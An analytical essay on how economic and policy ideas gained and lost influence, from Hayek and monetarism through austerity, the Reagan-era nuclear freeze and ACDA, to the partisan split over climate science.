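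The fund also helped bring Hayek to Chicago and supported Mises, who could not get an ordinary university post in America. SourceWatch's *William Volker Fund*, a wiki article, traces Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* and Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* to meetings of scholars that the fund supported. But *Hayek and the Chicago School* (Van Horn, 2015) finds that Hayek had little influence on the school's rise, despite spending twelve years at the same university.

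In Britain, Hayek's ideas spread mainly through the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA). Its founder, Antony Fisher, was a farmer who had read the *Reader's Digest* version of Hayek's book and went to ask him what to do. Hayek told him to stay out of politics and try to influence the people who shape opinion. Fisher set up the institute in 1955, and it published short papers by economists, including Hayek and Friedman, for journalists, teachers and politicians. It still documents the movement's history, and in 2022 it published *Scaling the Heights*, Butler's book on the Mont Pelerin Society.

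### How stagflation damaged Keynesian policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment for nearly a century. Many economists and officials came to believe from this "Phillips curve" that a government could reduce unemployment if it accepted somewhat more inflation. This idea came from Keynes's followers, since Keynes himself had died in 1946.

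Friedman and Edmund Phelps, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, separately objected to it in 1967. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If they expect prices to rise by 3%, they ask for 3% more just to stay level, and firms pass the cost on. Inflation therefore depends on what people expect as well as on unemployment:

inflation = expected inflation − a(u − u*)

Here u is the unemployment rate, u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady, which Friedman called the natural rate, and a measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap between them. Suppose u* is 6%, a is 0.5, and people expect inflation to be the same as last year. The government then spends enough to push unemployment down to 4%.

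| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 6% | 5% | 5% |

On the simple Phillips curve, inflation would return to 2% in year 5, when unemployment returns to its old rate. In the Friedman–Phelps version, inflation stays at 5% because people now expect it. To get it back to 2%, the government would have to accept 8% unemployment for three years.

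The American figures fitted the simple Phillips curve for a while. Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and inflation rose from 1.3% to 5.5%. In 1975, however, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%. In Britain that year, inflation reached 24%. Nobody who relied on the curve had expected this combination of stagnation and inflation, which people called "stagflation".

A Keynesian could reasonably blame the oil producers, who roughly quadrupled the price of oil in 1973 and 1974. More expensive oil raises prices and destroys jobs at the same time, whatever people expect. But American inflation and unemployment had already risen together in 1970, and Friedman and Phelps had published their argument before either event. This is an unusually clear case of evidence damaging an idea before politicians turned against it.

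In October 1974 Hayek shared the Nobel prize with Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish social democrat. The committee honoured Hayek's early work on money and the business cycle, most of it written before the war. The prize made him respectable again before any government had adopted his views. Margaret Thatcher became leader of the British Conservatives only the following February.

### Policy paradigms and the Thatcher government

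The standard account of what happened next in Britain is Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993). Hall distinguishes three degrees of change in policy. If a government pays a pension to relieve poverty among the old, raising the pension is a first-order change, and replacing it with another kind of help is a second-order change. A third-order change also alters the aim. Hall uses the term "policy paradigm" for the framework through which officials understand their aims, tools and problems. He borrows from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued that scientists work within a shared framework until too many results fail to fit it.

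Stagflation did not fit Keynesian theory, and British officials made a series of mistakes in trying to deal with it. They underestimated inflation in 1973 and tied wages to the cost of living, which drove inflation higher. They raised company taxes in the spring of 1974 and had to offer firms emergency relief by the autumn. In 1976 they tried to lower the pound slightly and set off a run on it, which ended with a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and deep spending cuts. The Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party that year that governments used to think they could spend their way out of a recession, but "that option no longer exists".

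Hall reports that British economists remained overwhelmingly Keynesian, so they did not lead this change. The alternative was monetarism, Friedman's doctrine that inflation comes from letting the money supply grow too fast. It appealed to Thatcher and her allies for political reasons, because it gave them new arguments for things many Conservatives already wanted, such as lower public spending and weaker trade unions. Even so, Hall thinks Labour's failures, which culminated in the collapse of its wage controls in the winter of 1979, probably did more than monetarism to win Thatcher the election that May.

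In office, Thatcher made inflation rather than unemployment the main concern of economic policy, and filled the cabinet's economic committees with monetarists. This was a victory for Friedman's economics more than for Hayek's. Hayek shared her hostility to planning and union power, but he doubted that a government could steer an economy by aiming at a single measure of money.

Ronald Reagan's government also cut taxes and regulation, but the American campaign against inflation began before he took office. In 1979 Jimmy Carter appointed Paul Volcker (no connection with the Volker Fund) to run the central bank, and Volcker raised interest rates sharply. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, while unemployment passed 10%, much as the Friedman–Phelps equation predicts. Both Callaghan and Carter had therefore moved away from Keynesian policy before they lost to opponents who rejected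 it on principle.

Hall also argues that supporters of rival paradigms cannot settle their dispute with evidence, because they disagree about which evidence counts. Blyth objects in *Paradigms and Paradox* (2013) that Hall relies on two different logics of learning, one of them the "Bayesian" idea that people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. Both logics appear in the British case. Callaghan abandoned a policy that had visibly failed, but the choice of monetarism to replace it owed a lot to what Conservatives already believed.

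### Keynes returns for eighteen months

By 2007 most leading economists thought that governments should leave slumps to central banks. The financial crisis of 2008 changed this within months. In *Consensus, Dissensus, and Economic Ideas*, Farrell and Quiggin trace the change through public statements and interviews. In November 2008 the head of the IMF proposed a worldwide stimulus of 2% of global output, and Britain announced a £20 billion package. The IMF had long opposed such policies, but its chief economist recalled that "the troops just went along".

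Germany resisted at first, and its finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, mocked the British for "crass Keynesianism". Germany's Council of Economic Experts, an independent body whose reports get wide press coverage, had opposed Keynesian policies since the early 1970s. But it now said the government's stimulus was too small. The chancellor, Angela Merkel, complained about experts who were not really experts. In January 2009 her government announced another €50 billion of stimulus.

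The agreement was partly an illusion, because officials at the European Central Bank were privately unhappy about the stimulus but kept quiet. This is close to what Kuran calls preference falsification. One German economist who objected asked whether his colleagues had all gone crazy.

The silence ended in 2010. Alberto Alesina, a Harvard economist, argued that cutting government spending could help growth by making investors more confident. In April the European Union's finance ministers had him present a paper and cited it in their official statement. Greece's debts were frightening investors, and the European Central Bank's president attacked the case for stimulus in the *Financial Times*. In June the G20 group of large economies effectively stopped coordinating stimulus, despite a warning from President Obama.

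Farrell and Quiggin call economic policy a "hinge" between politicians and economists, two groups with their own internal fights. Politicians want economists to endorse their plans, and economists gain prestige when politicians use their work. In 2010, German ministers needed only a few eminent economists to disagree in public for Germany to look like one side of a debate among experts. The finance ministers' invitation to Alesina raised his standing among economists, who then had to take his argument seriously.

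This explains the speed of both changes better than a shift in power between countries does, since Germany was no weaker in late 2008 than in 2010. It is less convincing as a full explanation of austerity. By 2010 the worst of the recession was over and Greece was close to default, so some governments would probably have started cutting spending even without support from economists at Harvard.

### One bad year in New Zealand

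The most influential paper of the austerity years was *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 rich countries by level of government debt and compared average economic growth in each group. Growth averaged about 3% or 4% a year when debt was below 90% of national income, and −0.1% when it was above. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, and George Osborne in Britain both cited the study. In 2013 it was the only evidence on debt and growth in the budget that Republicans passed in the House of Representatives.

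Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, obtained the original spreadsheet and calculated average growth of 2.2% for the high-debt group. They found three main problems. A formula stopped five rows early, leaving out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without explaining why. They also weighted each country equally, however many years it had spent in the group.

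| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, and a figure copied wrongly | −0.1% |

The spreadsheet error that many people remember lowered the average by only 0.3 points. The larger error came from excluding some years while giving each country equal weight. New Zealand had five high-debt years, and growth was strong in three of them. Reinhart and Rogoff kept only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of 2.4% growth. The other six countries in their high-debt group average about 1.2%.

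Equal weights have some justification, as Herndon and colleagues admit, because 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always preferred medians, which one extreme year affects much less than it affects averages. But in their corrected medians, growth fell only from 2.9% to 2.5% at the 90% debt line, and they accepted that there was no clear threshold. Even on the corrected averages, high-debt countries grew about a percentage point more slowly than those with debt of 60–90%. Slow growth also increases debt, so this doesn't show that debt caused the slower growth.

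German ministers had opposed stimulus in 2008, before the paper existed, so it did not cause the turn to austerity. The correction did not end austerity either. Supporters of spending cuts stayed dominant in the European Commission, according to Farrell and Quiggin, and in 2016 Germany again refused to join a stimulus. Politicians had used the number to defend a policy they already preferred, so they could keep the policy without it.

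### Did the organisations matter?

In 1982 Friedman explained his side's success by arguing that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". On this view, the Mont Pelerin Society and the IEA kept free-market ideas ready until politicians needed them in the 1970s. Another possibility is that stagflation would have revived those ideas without these groups. Bird observes in *The Collapse of Consensus* (2013) that economic crises have often ended one consensus and allowed another to form.

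Hall's history gives Friedman some support. Monetarism won partly because it was already the most fully developed alternative to Keynesian policy. Its main British rival, from a group at Cambridge, lost credibility when its predictions failed in 1975 and 1976.

It is less clear that the work depended on Hayek's network. Phelps reached the same conclusion as Friedman without belonging to the Chicago School, and Friedman had an ordinary post in a leading economics department. Hall also finds that new economic research institutes and press commentary multiplied between 1975 and 1979, after the Treasury's failures had weakened its authority, so the crisis caused part of the boom in outside advice. Pemberton and Oliver's *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* argues that battles of ideas inside the administration can matter as much as political struggles. If so, less of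 the change in policy was due to think tanks. The network's admirers and enemies both have reasons to exaggerate its power, since the story of a small group of thinkers changing the world suits both.

Keynes's ideas returned in 2008 without a Volker Fund, but they had better institutional backing than Hayek's ever had, because Keynesians had kept professorships, textbooks and newspaper columns throughout their years out of favour. The kind of crisis mattered too. The slump of the 1930s ruined Hayek's reputation among economists, and the inflation of the 1970s helped to restore it. In 2008 governments faced collapsing demand, for which Keynes had a remedy.

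So the crises probably determined which ideas came back, and organisations helped to supply a usable version of them. Control of government institutions seems to best explain why one revival lasted and the other did not. Thatcher had eleven years to appoint people who agreed with her. Carstensen, in *Of Paradigms and Power*, finds that later prime ministers, from John Major to David Cameron, adapted the framework they inherited rather than replacing it. The Keynesians of 2008 changed budgets but left in place Europe's deficit rules and the central bankers who had disliked the stimulus from the start.

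By 1985 Thatcher's ministers had all but abandoned the monetarists' remedy for inflation, strict targets for the money supply, because officials could not make them work. This did little harm to the wider programme, because the people in charge still thought inflation mattered most and looked for another way to control it.

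## Nuclear arms control and the freeze movement under Reagan

Thatcher protected her programme by appointing people who believed in it, whereas Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan used appointments to weaken nuclear arms control. Under Reagan, however, the public was moving towards arms control. In the spring of 1982 a majority of Americans told pollsters that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop building nuclear weapons, and that June hundreds of thousands demonstrated in New York.

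### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

When John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960, he complained that fewer than 100 people in the government were studying nuclear disarmament. The following year Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to advise the president, manage negotiations, do research and help check that other countries kept their promises. Krepon's *ACDA* quotes Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, who warned Congress that the agency could become "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Its first two directors were experienced Republicans, which helped reassure such sceptics.

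In the 1960s the agency helped negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its second director, Gerard Smith, led the American side in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972 the talks produced a treaty limiting defences against missiles and an interim agreement capping the number of missile launchers. Congress approved both by large majorities.

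The agency's first purge came within months of this success. Nixon distrusted arms controllers, and his adviser Henry Kissinger had negotiated with Moscow behind Smith's back. After Nixon's re-election in November 1972, the administration dismissed a fifth of the staff, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). Luther Carter's *Arms Control Agency* (1973) reported that the White House also asked every member of the agency's advisory committee to resign and chose a career diplomat to lead the next round of SALT. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, thought that an agency with an institutional interest in agreements should not be in charge of negotiating them. William Foster, the agency's first director, believed that someone was trying to abolish it "by indirection".

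Staff numbers recovered under Jimmy Carter and fell again under Reagan. The figures below come from *Information On ACDA's Personnel And Budget Levels And Related Matters* (1983) and *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources* (1984), two reports by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

| Fiscal year | Permanent posts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 189 | SALT about to begin |
| 1974 | 156 | After Nixon's cuts |
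| 1980 | 199 | After Carter signed a second SALT treaty |
| 1983 | 154 | After Reagan's cuts |
| 1985 | 174 | Planned, after a partial restoration |

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's budget fell from more than $18 million in 1981 to about $16 million in 1983. The agency had no confirmed deputy director for the first two and a half years of Reagan's presidency. In March 1983, Conahan told Congress in *The Functions and Activities of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the agency sat on more than 20 policy committees and chaired none of them. It had closed the office that ran its computer models of arms control proposals and given some of the models to the Defense Department. The staff had been unable to do any classified computing for six months because they had moved their one remaining computer into a room without the necessary shielding.

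Members of both parties objected. That August Reagan asked for another $2.1 million "to invigorate the Agency", and Congress authorised more than twice that increase. The request came three months after the House of Representatives voted for a nuclear freeze, so the administration may have wanted to look serious about arms control. But the agency's leaders now doubted its purpose. Kenneth Adelman, who became director in 1983, argued that arms treaties don't guarantee peace. His office said he saw the president and secretary of state more often than his recent predecessors had, but Gerard Smith said in 1986 that the agency's influence over the previous four years had been "nil, maybe negative".

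### The freeze proposal

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher in Massachusetts, wrote a four-page proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze was easier to understand than the SALT agreements, which set complicated ceilings for particular kinds of launcher. Activists put the idea on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts that November. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day, according to Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

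Reagan's first year in office made the freeze campaign national. His administration began the largest peacetime military build-up in American history, and some of its members talked about fighting a limited nuclear war. The administration also took more than a year to propose talks on long-range weapons. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), says that this delay left a gap that the freeze movement filled. In a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982, 60% of Americans favoured a freeze, although 43% had never heard of the campaign for one.

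This fits Wlezien's thermostat model, and so do views on military spending. The *1986 Chicago Council Survey* found that, after five years of rising budgets, Americans believed the United States had restored a favourable military balance and were less keen on further increases.

The main dispute was over whether the two arsenals were roughly equal. If they were, an immediate freeze would be safer than continuing the arms race. Reagan thought that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would make its lead permanent. His supporters pointed to the large Soviet land-based missiles, which might be able to destroy the American ones in a surprise attack. Critics replied that American submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. Lowenthal and Freedman found that the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers, bigger missiles and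 newer equipment.

Opponents had a stronger argument about verification. Each country could see the other's deployments and full missile tests from a distance, but not what the other's factories were making. A complete freeze would therefore have needed on-site inspections, which the Soviet government had often refused to allow.

On 12 June 1982 a huge crowd gathered in New York during a United Nations special session on disarmament. The FBI estimated the crowd at 500,000, while the Nautilus Institute's *Freeze* (2012) puts it at one million. That November, freeze proposals won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared.

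In August 1982 the House narrowly rejected an immediate freeze, voting by 204 to 202 for a version in which both sides would first reduce their weapons. On 4 May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but the resolution committed neither side to much. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), until the two countries ratified an agreement, nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising its nuclear weapons and deploying new ones. Even after a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Reagan complained, with some justification, that the text was "so internally inconsistent that interpretation is difficult" (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1983). Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In October the Senate set aside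 Edward Kennedy's freeze amendment by 58 to 40.

### The charge of Soviet direction

White House staff took the movement seriously from the spring of 1982. The national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. Maar found memos in Reagan's presidential library that discuss how to defeat the movement or take over its message. One aide recommended adopting the word "freeze", and Reagan endorsed a resolution for a freeze that would begin only after deep reductions. Another aide warned against deriding people whose views might rest on moral conviction.

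Reagan did not always follow that advice. At a press conference on 11 November 1982, nine days after the ballot victories, he said most supporters were sincere but that there was "no question about foreign agents" who had helped instigate the movement.

The evidence showed that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement. Edward O'Malley of the FBI had told a House committee that the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave money to the American Communist Party, that party members had helped plan the New York demonstration, and that KGB officers were asking contacts to join the peace movement. But he added that he would not attribute the large turnout to these efforts. Clark later included that statement among the quotations he sent Reagan to support his claim, in the file *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982).

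Forsberg answered more specific accusations in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. A *Reader's Digest* article had emphasized the campaign's founding conference, which took place a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze in a speech. She pointed out that she had published her proposal almost a year before the speech. Two Soviet guests did speak at the conference, openly and by invitation, but they were unenthusiastic about a freeze and wanted the Senate to ratify the second SALT treaty instead. The Soviet government saw the movement as useful, but nobody showed that it had created the movement or chosen its aims.

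The charge persuaded many people anyway. In a December poll for TIME, 39% of registered voters agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. Only 32% saw the freeze as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38% in June. The November ballots had shown that the proposal was popular, so opponents probably had more to gain from attacking the people behind it than from arguing against it.

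### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, that a nuclear war could freeze the planet. Powell (2023) treats the article as one of two media events that brought nuclear war back to public attention that autumn. The study behind the article, by Sagan and four other scientists, did not appear in *Science* until 23 December.

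Their model started with the smoke from burning cities and forests. Smoke high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms while the ground cools. The share of direct sunlight that passes through depends on the smoke's optical depth, τ:

share of direct light = e^(−τ)

About 14% of direct light gets through at an optical depth of 2, and less than 2% gets through at a depth of 4. Sagan and his colleagues calculated that a war using several thousand megatons of explosives could reduce average light to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons aimed at cities might produce an optical depth above 2 for weeks.

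They used a single column of air to represent half the planet, with no winds to bring warmth from the oceans and no seasons. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson later used a three-dimensional model that included both, and reported in 1986 that the cooling would be much smaller, closer to the difference between summer and autumn. They still thought that crop failures could be disastrous. In 2007, Alan Robock and others found with a newer climate model that the smoke could stay up for years and cause severe cooling. The least certain part is now the amount of smoke. A group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that a regional war would send too little soot into the upper atmosphere to change the climate much. Robock and his colleagues dispute this.

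Politics affected what people thought the nuclear winter finding meant more than whether they accepted it. Sagan argued for cutting both arsenals until no war could cause a nuclear winter. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that severe cooling was possible, and that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defence. Many conservatives rejected the theory as propaganda. Their one fair complaint was that the publicity campaign began before other scientists could read the paper. But their hostility came well before the 1986 results, so those results cannot have caused it. Schneider and Thompson are better evidence that science can correct itself across political lines, because their own earlier modelling had supported the theory.

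### Why the freeze did not decide the 1984 election

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. The simplest explanation is that most people who wanted a freeze were not angry with Reagan for opposing it. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported a survey in which 60% of evangelical Christians and 75% of other Americans favoured an immediate, verifiable freeze. Yet 43% of the general public approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms and only 34% disapproved. The western Massachusetts towns that voted for both Reagan and the freeze in 1980 were an early sign of this.

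Someone could want a freeze and also think that Reagan would get a better deal than Mondale. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), which opposed the freeze, points out that Americans had long rejected any agreement that would leave their country weaker or depend on trusting the Soviet Union. Before the election, Yankelovich and Doble's *Public mood* similarly described a public that disliked communism but no longer saw the Soviet Union in black and white.

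Reagan also made it harder to portray him as the candidate of nuclear war. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down missiles that critics called "Star Wars". He said it might one day make nuclear weapons obsolete, which was a larger promise than a freeze. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about talks with Moscow. Maar thinks SDI took away the movement's momentum, and that politicians had already weakened the movement by using its popularity to win elections and then diluting the resolution. Members of Congress could vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and choose which vote to publicize.

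The economy probably mattered more than any of this. Unemployment fell from nearly 11% at the end of 1982 to just over 7% by the election. The ballot measures had covered only nuclear weapons, so they showed which side people took but not how important the issue was to them.

### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty?

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check compliance. Such inspections had seemed out of reach when Lowenthal and Freedman wrote about the freeze.

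The historian Lawrence Wittner and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credit public pressure with moving Reagan towards negotiation. The timing of his early proposals supports them, especially in Europe. In November 1981, weeks after enormous demonstrations in European capitals, Reagan first offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. He announced his proposal on long-range weapons in May 1982, when freeze resolutions were multiplying in Congress. In *Who Set Off the Nuclear Freeze?*, a newspaper column from that period, Harsch reported that White House advisers saw serious negotiation as the only way to defuse the movement.

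But a government can open talks to quiet its critics without wanting the talks to succeed. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers thought the 1981 offer was meant to produce a stalemate, because it required the Soviet Union to destroy missiles it already had in exchange for the United States giving up missiles it had not yet deployed. American missiles began to arrive in Europe in November 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. By the time the two sides reached agreement, the freeze campaign had been in decline for several years.

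Paul Lettow and other historians instead emphasise Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him "greatly depressed". In Reykjavik in 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, when no protest movement was strong enough to make him do so. Maar objects that this account neglects domestic politics and how many people Reagan's own build-up had frightened. But Reagan could have had political reasons to talk about peace and also meant what he said.

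Conservatives credit Reagan's military build-up. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* says that his "robust defense policies" brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, the Soviets did agree to return, and the American missiles in Europe gave the United States something to trade. But the build-up had been under way for years without producing a treaty.

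Gorbachev best explains why a treaty came in 1987. The final terms were close to Reagan's 1981 offer, so the Soviets had changed their position more. Gorbachev had insisted that any deal limit SDI, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. He also accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Wittner argues that Western antinuclear scientists and doctors influenced Gorbachev, which would give the movement some credit for his decisions. Protest seems to have helped prompt the offer, and Reagan's own views helped him sign when Gorbachev accepted it. Some conservatives then accused Reagan of serving Soviet propaganda, much as he had accused supporters of the freeze.

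### What outlived the agency

ACDA survived the Reagan administration but closed after the Cold War ended. In 1993 President Clinton decided to strengthen it, after two independent studies had recommended keeping it separate, according to GAO's *ACDA Revitalization* (1993). The Heritage Foundation argued that there was too little left to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. Jesse Helms had more leverage, as chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had helped to negotiate, and Krepon recounts that he let it go to the full Senate only on condition that the State Department absorb the agency. Clinton accepted, so ACDA's supporters got the treaty, which still bans chemical weapons, but lost the agency, which closed in 1999.

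The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but other treaties have lasted less well. A president can withdraw from a treaty about as easily as cut an agency's staff. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking the latter. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

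The agency's expertise moved to the State Department, where a reorganisation in 2005 and 2006 damaged morale (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). In 2021, Goodby and Koplow were still arguing in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* that the field needed its own institution. Other experts had moved to universities. Matthew Bunn of Harvard, whose father drafted the law that created ACDA, recalls that many American specialists began their careers there.

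The university arms control centres had separate funding. The Ford Foundation helped to establish those at Harvard and Stanford in the 1970s, so researchers there could continue their work while Reagan's appointees ran the agency. That funding depended on the judgement of a few donors. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field, after an outside evaluation found no clear path to its programme's main goal.

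## Climate science and the split between American parties

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas was already warming the planet. Doubting him was not yet a Republican position, and Reagan's vice-president, George H. W. Bush, promised in his presidential campaign that year to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

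As president, Bush signed a 1990 law that requires the government to report on climate change to Congress at least every four years. In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention in Rio de Janeiro, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. Both parties accepted the warning about climate change but disagreed about how much to do. Bush's negotiators kept binding emission cuts out of the convention, while Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, wanted much stronger action.

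### Kyoto and the campaign for doubt

Opponents organised as binding limits came closer. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes a countermovement of conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians that formed in the early 1990s, partly with oil and coal money. It promoted a few scientists who disputed the mainstream findings. American journalists tend to present both sides of a story, so these scientists got far more coverage than their standing in the field justified. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders joined the attack on climate research.

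The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car makers, told the public that climate science was too uncertain to act on. In 1995, however, its own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established.

Democrats were not united behind costly action either. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from emissions limits. The resolution's lead sponsor was Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators agreed that December, set limits only for rich countries, and President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. McCright and Dunlap report that climate change then faded from national politics and that many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking the science. George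 W. Bush questioned the evidence during the 2000 campaign and rejected Kyoto soon after taking office.

In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He warned that voters would change their views if they came to believe that the science was settled. The memo shows that the party's advisers saw doubt as useful regardless of the evidence. It is weaker evidence that the advice influenced anyone. Bush had used the same argument two years earlier, and the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell only from 47% to 42% in the year after the memo. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults for these polls, so each party's figure comes from a few hundred people and can easily change by five points by chance.

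### From a shared sofa to the 2010 primaries

Republicans could still support climate policy in 2008. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) reports that Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, held nearly identical positions on it. That spring, Al Gore's advocacy group paid for a television advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, who had led the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, called for action on climate change.

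The agreement broke down within two years. In June 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes how groups such as Americans for Prosperity, funded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, turned the anger of that year's Tea Party protests against the bill. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who had voted against the bill but accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a huge margin in 2010. Climate was only part of the reason, because he had also angered the party's right by voting for the bank rescue. Gingrich, running for president in 2011, called the sofa advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in years.

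Political scientists disagree about whether party leaders polarise their voters or activists push the leaders. The cases of Inglis and Gingrich are evidence of pressure from below. Gingrich had signalled to other Republicans that he supported climate action, but he ended up changing his own mind rather than theirs.

### When did the voters split?

Gallup's annual polls show the timing in more detail. The figures below are the share of people who said the effects of global warming had already begun. Dunlap and colleagues compiled the figures up to 2016, and the last row comes from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*.

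| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 54% | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2008 | 61% | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2009 | 53% | 32% | 68% | 36 |
| 2010 | 50% | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2012 | 52% | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| 2016 | 59% | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | 61% | 28% | 82% | 54 |

Most of the early gap on this question opened before Obama's election, mainly because the Democratic share rose by 24 points from 1997 to 2008, while the Republican share fell by six. Republican opinion shifted more on what causes the warming. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell from 53% in 2001 to 40% in 2008, while the Democratic share barely changed, at around 70%.

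In the first year of the 2009–2010 break, belief fell by ten points among Republicans and eight among Democrats. The parties moved apart only in the second year, and by 2012 the gap was smaller than before Obama took office, so the break was much sharper among politicians than among their voters. The widest gap is recent. Since 2016, belief has fallen by 13 points among Republicans and risen by seven among Democrats.

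A survey that Yale and George Mason universities have run since 2008 found a similar fall and recovery. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening dropped from 71% in November 2008 to 57% in January 2010, then climbed back to 70% by September 2012. It was 68% in April 2026, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication.

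Most of the fall among Republicans in Gallup's polls came before "Climategate", which many people blamed for it. In November 2009 somebody published thousands of stolen emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics claimed that they exposed fraud. Ten of the 13 points that Republicans lost between 2008 and 2010 had gone by March 2009, eight months before the theft became public and before the Tea Party's summer of protests. The second Yale survey can't rule out the emails as a cause, because people answered it about a month after they were published.

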